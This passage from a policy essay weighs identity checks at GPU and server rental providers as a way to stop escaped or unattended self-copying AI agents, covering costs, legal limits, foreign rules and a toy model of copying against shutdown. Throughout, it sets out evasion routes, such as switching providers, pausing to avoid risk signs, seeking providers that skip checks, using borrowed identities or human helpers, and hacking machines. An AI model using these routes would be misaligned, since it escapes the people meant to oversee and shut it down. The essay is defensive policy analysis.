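A low threshold would be easy to avoid even without false names. Under a limit of 10²¹ operations, an agent could move its RTX 4090 rental to another provider every 34 days, and each provider would start counting from zero. To stop this, providers would have to pool their records. For customers near the threshold, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. With a threshold of 10²¹, those customers would include a large share of everyone who rents a GPU for more than a few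 weeks.

### What a check costs

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) assumed that its proposed identity rule would require 20 minutes of a manager's time for each new account, at a cost of $39. It estimated that writing the identification program would take 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, and that updating it would cost each provider about $4,900 to $39,600 a year.

The total came to between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is for 25 providers, and the high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. The average cost per provider would be about $11,000 a year at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

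These estimates are probably too low for a rule that reached every small customer. The department assumed that each provider would open only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year, but a provider would have to check its American customers too. At $39 each, every million extra customers would cost $39 million.

The i2Coalition, whose members would have to pay for the checks, expects much higher costs. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. For a host with 2,000 customers who each pay $10 a month, that is more than four years' revenue. The coalition also says that providers rarely ask who owns their corporate customers, and that this information is often confidential. Twenty minutes seems optimistic for a company with several layers of owners.

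However, a small host can pay an outside company to check documents, as is*hosting does, instead of building its own system. The $1 million estimate is more a warning about what badly designed rules could cost than a typical price.

Even a $39 check would be expensive for the smallest customers. It costs about as much as four months' rent on a $10-a-month server, or eight times Vast.ai's $5 minimum purchase. Either the customer would pay for it, or the provider would lose money on many short rentals. A cheaper automated check would help, but someone would still have to deal with the customers it wrongly rejected.

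The Department of Commerce decided against exempting small providers because attackers could use an unregulated small host to reach the rest of the network. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which can run on one small server and could avoid identity checks by renting it from an exempt provider.

The i2Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on a KYC review and took 31 to 210 days to complete it. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 employees working on KYC, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That is roughly 0.7 to 8 reviews per employee each month, so these were probably reviews of complicated corporate clients. The figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking a student's passport, though they are more useful for estimating the cost of tracing a shell company's owners.

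Egan and Heim report a broader estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on all financial-crime compliance in 2022. The Commerce Department's highest estimate for cloud companies is less than half a per cent of that.

The benefits of the banks' spending are much harder to establish. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also made more effort to avoid the reports. Penalties can therefore make companies file reports, but this doesn't show that the reports reduce crime. Neither Egan and Heim nor the i2Coalition gives a figure for the crime that banking checks prevent. Shell companies have remained a problem despite decades of checks.

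In 2023, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, made up largely of industry executives, concluded that identity checks on cloud customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The i2Coalition relies heavily on this finding. But the finding concerns people who can show a real passport or pay someone who has one, so it applies less to an escaped agent, which would have to forge a document or find a helper.

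### Three designs for the same server

Suppose that an escaped agent tries to rent an RTX 4090 for $350 a month and run a small open-weight model on it.

If identity checks applied only above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the provider would rent an AI agent a computer without ever checking its identity. Honest small customers would pay nothing extra and disclose nothing new.

If the law required a check on every GPU rental, an AI agent would have to prove an identity before the machine started. This would stop it unless it had a convincing forgery or a human helper. But every student and hobbyist who rents a GPU would face the same check, and the check would miss abandoned agents and those that buy model output by the call.

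A provider could also start with a light check and ask for documents only when it saw signs of risk. These might include payment from a new crypto wallet, or a machine that ran day and night without a person ever logging in. The 2024 proposed rule contains the beginnings of this design. AGORA's text of the rule calls for "risk-based" procedures that reflect how a customer opened the account and what identifying information is available.

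Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 customers, of whom 5 per cent pay in cryptocurrency and 20 per cent run a machine nonstop for a week. If the two habits are unrelated, 1,000 customers will do both. Checking only these customers at $39 each would cost $39,000, compared with $3.9 million for checking everyone. Most of the 1,000 would be honest, but the check would take them only a few minutes and they would keep their accounts.

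| | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Check on every GPU rental | Check after signs of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent on an RTX 4090 | Missed | Stopped, unless it has a false or borrowed identity | Perhaps stopped, after about a week |
| Abandoned agent on an RTX 4090 | Missed | Missed | Caught if the check needs a fresh answer from the owner |
| Agent on an ordinary server, buying output by the call | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the rule covers ordinary servers |
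| Customers checked, out of 100,000 | Almost none | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost at $39 each | Almost nothing | $3.9 million | $39,000 |

An agent that learned the signs could avoid them by pausing for a few hours every few days or finding a card to pay with, as bank customers learned to stay below $10,000. Providers could keep some of the signs secret and change them, but honest customers would then struggle to find out why they had been singled out.

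The other weakness is delay, because a provider needs time to see that use is continuous. The provider could limit new customers to one small machine until they had either passed a document check or built up an ordinary record. That would keep an agent from multiplying during its first week and would inconvenience few students. Combining risk signs with this limit looks like the best of the three designs for small servers. The provider could also require a thorough check above a high threshold, much as Egan and Heim suggested.

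### Privacy, anonymity and lost customers

A check on every rental would create large new stores of identity documents. The i2Coalition warns that small companies would have to build secure systems to keep sensitive data for years, even after customers had left. A leak could expose even people who had briefly tried a server.

Providers could reduce this danger by deleting the documents after the check, since stopping an agent at sign-up depends more on the result of the check than on the stored image. The contractor for is*hosting normally deletes them, and the 2024 proposed rule would allow deletion because it accepts a description of a document in place of a copy.

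Some people have strong reasons not to give their name. The i2Coalition mentions people under repressive governments who depend on private connections, forums and file storage. It expects identity checks to make some users give up these services, lie or choose a foreign provider. A rule could exempt companies that sell private connections, but some people rent a small server and set up their own. An agent would want the same kind of server, so better definitions can't resolve this conflict. A check that begins only after signs of risk would spare many of these users, but those who paid in cryptocurrency and kept the server running would look like the agent.

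The coalition also expects American providers to lose business, because foreign competitors could offer simpler sign-up and lower prices. Egan and Heim share the concern and want the US to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. Their scheme is less exposed to this problem because, by their figures, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide are large enough for a big training run, and American technology companies own most of them. A customer who wants one small server has far more choice. It is unknown how many customers would leave over a five-minute check.

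Identity checks might also reduce the monitoring that providers already do. The i2Coalition argues that paperwork would take money away from the specialists they employ to look for abuse. Only monitoring can find an abandoned agent, so if providers cut their monitoring teams to pay for passport checks, more unattended agents could be left running than before.

### The Fourth and First Amendments

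The US Constitution limits how far such monitoring could go. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines what the government could make compute providers report about AI training. It doesn't discuss unattended agents, but most of its analysis also applies to them.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches, but courts generally don't extend that protection to information people voluntarily give a company. Customers therefore have only a weak claim to privacy in the names, payment details and IP addresses they give a provider, and probably in records of how much compute they bought. But Lu argues that customers can reasonably expect encrypted data to stay private, although courts haven't settled the question for cloud storage.

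A company that searches its own systems for its own reasons doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment, but the law can treat it as a government agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court found that Google was not a government agent when it scanned for images of child abuse. The law required Google to report the images it knew about, but not to look for them. A law that ordered providers to search customers' files for unattended AI agents would be much easier to challenge.

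The First Amendment also limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts usually allow it to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that aren't too burdensome. Lu expects that requiring providers to report names, payments and chip-hours would pass this test, but sees more difficulty in making them judge whether a model could be used maliciously. By the same reasoning, requiring providers to report accounts that "no person seems to control" would be risky because that is a matter of opinion, and it would be safer to have them report accounts nobody had logged in to for 90 days.

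Forcing providers to break their own encryption would be the hardest measure to defend. Lu argues that it would make companies write code that contradicts their promises to customers. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help opening a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the issue.

A plain identity check avoids most of these problems because the provider collects facts from the customer without opening any files. It is harder to say who has the power to require one. The 2024 proposed rule relies on a law about foreign emergencies, and the i2Coalition doubts that this law lets the Commerce Department regulate dealings entirely between Americans. A rule against unattended agents would have to cover those dealings, because an escaped agent can claim to be American and an abandoned one may have an American owner. Congress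 could remove the doubt by passing a law that applied to every customer.

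## Would agents refused by one provider simply find another?

Even if a law covered every American customer, an agent could still look for a provider that doesn't check. Whether that defeats the checks depends on the race between copying and shutdown that Qu and colleagues describe. A line of copies persists as long as the number of new copies that each existing copy starts per day is larger than the share of copies that people shut down per day.

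### A toy example of the race

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each copy tries once a day to rent a machine from a provider it picks at random. A share c of providers check identity and refuse 95 per cent of the agents that apply. The other providers refuse nobody. Then

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} = (1 - c) + 0.05\,c$$

Suppose also that people shut down 10 per cent of the copies each day, so λ_takedown is 0.1.

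| Providers that check | New copies per copy per day | What happens to the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Doubles every 18 hours |
| 90% | 0.145 | Doubles every 15 days |
| 94.7% | 0.1 | Stays level |
| 99% | 0.06 | Halves every 17 days |
| All | 0.05 | Halves every 14 days |

Raising the coverage of identity checks from 90 to 99 per cent turns growth into decline. At 90 per cent, the few providers that don't check still account for more than two-thirds of successful rentals.

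Luck also matters while a line is small. With checks at 90 per cent of providers, a single copy's line has a 69 per cent chance of dying out (0.1 divided by 0.145), because somebody may shut the copy down before it has multiplied. For ten copies, the chance is about 2 per cent, so catching an agent early helps a lot.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy tried twice a day, the number of copies would grow even if 99 per cent of providers ran checks. If half the agents could pass the check, each copy could still start a new one every two days even if every provider ran checks. The 95 per cent refusal rate seemed cautious in 2025, when models failed AISI's identity task completely and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) listed identity checks among the few remaining obstacles to replication. It may be too high for the models of late 2026.

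The example also leaves out the cost of renting. Running a thousand copies on rented RTX 4090s would cost $350,000 a month, so most lines would run out of money long before they had tried every provider.

### An agent that chooses its provider

An agent can look for a provider that skips the check instead of choosing at random, since some providers advertise that they don't ask for a name. Even if only one provider in a hundred skips the check, every attempt succeeds if the agent knows which one. Only one copy of the agent has to find that provider, because it can pass the address on to the others.

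If one provider still doesn't check identities, the outcome depends on how many machines it has, what it charges and how fast it closes accounts. If it has 200 free machines, an agent can't run more than 200 copies of itself there, however fast it spreads at first. Persuading that provider to check would force all 200 copies to move, even though checks at another 50 providers would change nothing.

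If refused agents gather at one provider, investigators know where to look, and the provider can shut down every copy at once. Identity checks at only some providers could therefore still help if authorities concentrated on the providers without them. They would help much less if one of those providers was in a country that ignored the authorities' requests.

Al Ramiah and colleagues face a similar problem in their plan for pausing dangerous training runs. They say the plan is liable to fail if any of its three parts is missing. Small servers are harder to cover, because an agent could rent one from almost any hosting company in the world.

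### Identity rules outside the United States

Some of those companies already have to ask who their customers are. In China, the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) requires providers of cloud services, server hosting, proxy services and domain name registration to obtain customers' real identity information, and forbids them to serve anyone who doesn't supply it. The country's general real-name rule doesn't mention cloud services, according to CSET's translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

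Related Chinese rules make it harder to reuse a false or borrowed identity. Phone companies must register their users' real names, banks must identify the beneficial owners of accounts, and the state limits how many phone cards and bank accounts a person may have. An agent with one helper would therefore struggle to open a hundred accounts. The law also bans platforms that handle text-message verification in bulk, which suggests people had been using them to get past phone checks.

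The large cloud providers apply these rules in their Chinese regions. According to Amazon Web Services' *FAQs*, a company needs a Chinese business license to register there, and an ordinary AWS account doesn't give access. Microsoft likewise says a company needs a business license to verify its real name in China.

China's identity-check requirement largely stops at the border, even within one company. Alibaba Cloud requires customers of its Chinese website to verify their identity before they buy anything. Its international website asks for an email address and a phone number from outside mainland China, and requires identity verification only in certain cases, such as renting machines on the mainland. An agent refused on the Chinese website might therefore be able to rent machines elsewhere through the international one. It would still need a way to pay, and the methods Alibaba lists for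 that site are cards, PayPal and bank transfers.

India's rule is closer to the 2024 US proposal but goes further. CERT-In (2022), the government's computer emergency response team, ordered data centers, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers to record customers' validated names, the dates and purpose of the rental, and the IP addresses they used. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after a customer leaves, compared with two in the US proposal, and the order isn't limited to foreigners. Validation was evidently the hard part, since the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave providers until September 25 of that year to set it up.

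Russia has required hosting companies to identify all their clients since December 2023. Gorodissky's *Russia Introduced New Requirements for Hosting Providers* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists several accepted methods, including a Russian digital signature, a Russian company's registration documents, and payment from a bank account in Russia or the Eurasian Economic Union. Foreign companies generally need a local representative. But at one Russian host, customers can identify themselves by entering a code sent to a mobile phone, according to Rucenter's *Identification of hosting owners*. That check identifies a customer only as well as the phone company knows its subscriber, and AISI's tests of opening a cloud account already included text-message verification as a step.

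If an American law required identity checks, agents would be more likely to turn to countries without such rules, or to the international websites of companies that check customers only in their home market. They would gain little by moving to China, India or Russia, which also require identity checks, though it is less clear how strictly providers there apply the rules.

Limited capacity abroad can also make it harder for a refused agent to find another provider. According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act partly because computing capacity in the EU is limited and geographically concentrated. That shortage would hinder an agent looking for eight B300s but would hardly affect one looking for a $10 server. The act is meant to increase the supply.

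### Permissionless networks and machines that nobody rents

An agent with a funded wallet could still rent from a permissionless network such as Akash. But the network can supply only the machines its members offer, and a machine's owner can close a lease at any time, so an agent there has to be ready to move.

Anonymous servers may also cost more. Dogariu and Pouwelse assumed in their simulation that one costs €98 a month, several times the price of an ordinary server. The machines may differ in size, so the gap is only rough evidence of a premium for anonymity.

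**Owned machines.** No cloud provider checks the identity of someone who runs an agent on a home computer. The computer doesn't need to be powerful if the agent buys model output by the call. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The distinctive part of each agent is about 50 KB of text files, which take about a second to copy to another machine. An agent that runs its own small model also needs a GPU, but Puri's figures show that older second-hand ones are affordable.

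To run on owned machines, an agent has to find a person to set up the computer and plug it in, and that person can later unplug it or talk to the police. If finding each helper took a month, each copy would start about 0.03 new copies a day, well below the shutdown rate in the toy example. Owned machines are thus a good refuge for an agent whose maker wants to keep it running, but an escaped agent would spread slowly through them.

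An agent might also hack into computers instead of renting them. *Adaptive agentic worms are here* describes an experiment in which self-copying agents spread to just over 60 per cent of a deliberately vulnerable test network in a week, although their heavy use of compute would be easy to notice.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A long exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, touched on whether rented compute is a good place to stop such agents. It began with the post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Segerie supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour and asks whether an AI can earn that much continuously. If it can, its copies can multiply, and people would have to remove every copy, since any that remained could start again.

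A sceptical reply argued that such agents would live "at the fringes of human society", constantly fighting attempts to find them, with far less compute than the leading AI companies. Once they spent large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The reply argued that the crimes an agent might commit to get money are hard to stop, but its payments for compute are easier to stop. Agents would also be easier to detect if they ran more copies.

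Others replied that a lockdown would have to cover everyone who rents or buys a server with eight H100s, and that too many companies offer them. One participant had rented three such servers the week before without any KYC check. An agent that every provider refused could still hire people to buy chips or set up a company for it. If some countries tightened their rules, others might relax theirs to attract business.

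The participants disagreed only about whether a few rogue agents could survive a determined effort to remove them. The participant who argued most fully that such agents would be hard to eliminate accepted that people could limit their scale, and didn't expect them to obtain even 5 per cent of the world's GPUs.

Prices in late 2026 suggest that the sceptics are right about large rentals but wrong about small ones. Providers have few B300s to spare, and a customer who rents eight of them pays $54,400 a month, which is enough to justify a phone call to check who they are. Thousands of companies rent out ordinary servers, and none of them can afford to investigate a customer who pays $10.

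### Fewer, slower and poorer agents

Qu and colleagues think central control can make such agents rarer but not eliminate them, because an agent can spread its copies across providers and countries and use a crypto wallet to avoid depending on any one institution. They also warn that even a small number of agents could be harmful, since early botnets were rare too and still did lasting damage. But if checks can reduce the number of unattended agents and leave the rest slower and with less money, the benefit could be large.

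Suppose that m new agents escape or start up without supervision each day, and that all of them copy themselves as in the toy example. As long as people shut copies down faster than new ones start, the number running at once settles at

$$n = \frac{m}{\lambda_{\text{takedown}} - \lambda_{\text{spawn}}}$$

With one new agent a day and checks at 99 per cent of providers, there would be about 25 agents. If λ_spawn rose to 0.09, there would be 100, and above 0.1 only money and machines would limit the number. Preventing copying entirely would still leave ten, because new agents keep appearing. A modest improvement in checks therefore matters most when λ_spawn is close to 0.1.

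Checks that fail to stop a line of copies can still slow its growth. In the toy example, one copy becomes a thousand in about eight days with no checks, but takes about five months when 90 per cent of providers have them. The delay gives people time to notice the line and improve the defences, but an agent that already knows of an unchecked provider would not be slowed.

Making agents pay more for computing is harder at present, because the marketplaces with few identity checks also tend to be the cheapest. That would change if those marketplaces started checking identities and the remaining providers charged extra for not doing so.

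Suppose an agent earns $870 a month, like the blogging agent that Qu and colleagues cite, and rents an RTX 4090 for $350. The remaining $520 would cover a copy's first month of rent about every 20 days. If providers that don't check identity charged $700, the agent would have $170 left and could afford a copy only about every four months. Both rates are below the toy example's shutdown rate of 0.1 a day, so with such small earnings the agent and its copies would die out, whatever the providers checked.

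Competition might reduce those earnings further. According to another reply to Segerie, companies will run profitable agents under human supervision, pushing the price of AI work down, or the price of compute up, until unsupervised agents earn no surplus. An agent that paid double for its machine would fail first. This competition wouldn't affect an agent that lived on savings, donations or theft. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent needn't always be profitable, as long as it does well in some narrow line of work or in some periods.

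Their proposals fit this more modest aim. They suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, adding costs for fully automated participants, and requiring human verification in sensitive settings. They would also let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, which works against a copy at any provider, whether or not that provider checks identity.

### What records add to the speed of shutdown

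Records also help people shut copies down faster. Suppose they link each copy to one other through a shared name, phone number or wallet, so that whoever finds one can shut down both. Each copy then stops when people find either it or its partner, which doubles λ_takedown from 0.1 to 0.2. In the toy example, the number of copies then falls even if only 90 per cent of providers run checks.

China's fraud law provides for this kind of search. When the police ask, internet companies must check all the accounts registered with a phone card suspected of involvement in fraud. Depending on the risk, they can restrict or close those accounts and bar the user from registering again. An agent could defeat the search by using a new identity for each copy of itself, but it would need many identities, and a shared source of money might still connect them.

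Investigators also need to get the records quickly, often from another country. Since August 18, 2026, judicial authorities in one EU member state have been able to order providers in another, including certain cloud services, to hand over data directly, as CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* explains. Providers normally have ten days to comply, but only eight hours in an emergency involving an imminent threat, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data while they formally request it.

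The choice of deadline matters a lot when an agent copies itself. In the toy example with checks at 90 per cent of providers, the line grows by 57 per cent in ten days and by less than 2 per cent in eight hours. If its agents knew of an unchecked provider, the line would grow by about a third in eight hours, and within ten days it would be running on every machine it could pay for. An agent that was only writing blog posts would presumably not count as an emergency, so the ten-day deadline would apply.

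Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that the European orders cover only data a provider has already stored when the order arrives. A host that never asked for a customer's name has none to hand over, although a payment record or an IP address might help identify the customer. Member states' implementation of the system also has significant gaps, according to Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026).

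Knowing who started an agent matters to governments as well as the police. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once self-copying agents are loose in an open environment, no single party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. Their actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, but identifying that organisation requires a record.

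*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes making that organisation or person liable for copies that an agent creates without registering them. Under its proposal, the law could also require registered agents to report any unregistered agent they encounter. These reports could expose copies running on providers that don't check customers' identities, as long as registered agents could tell an unregistered agent from a human customer.
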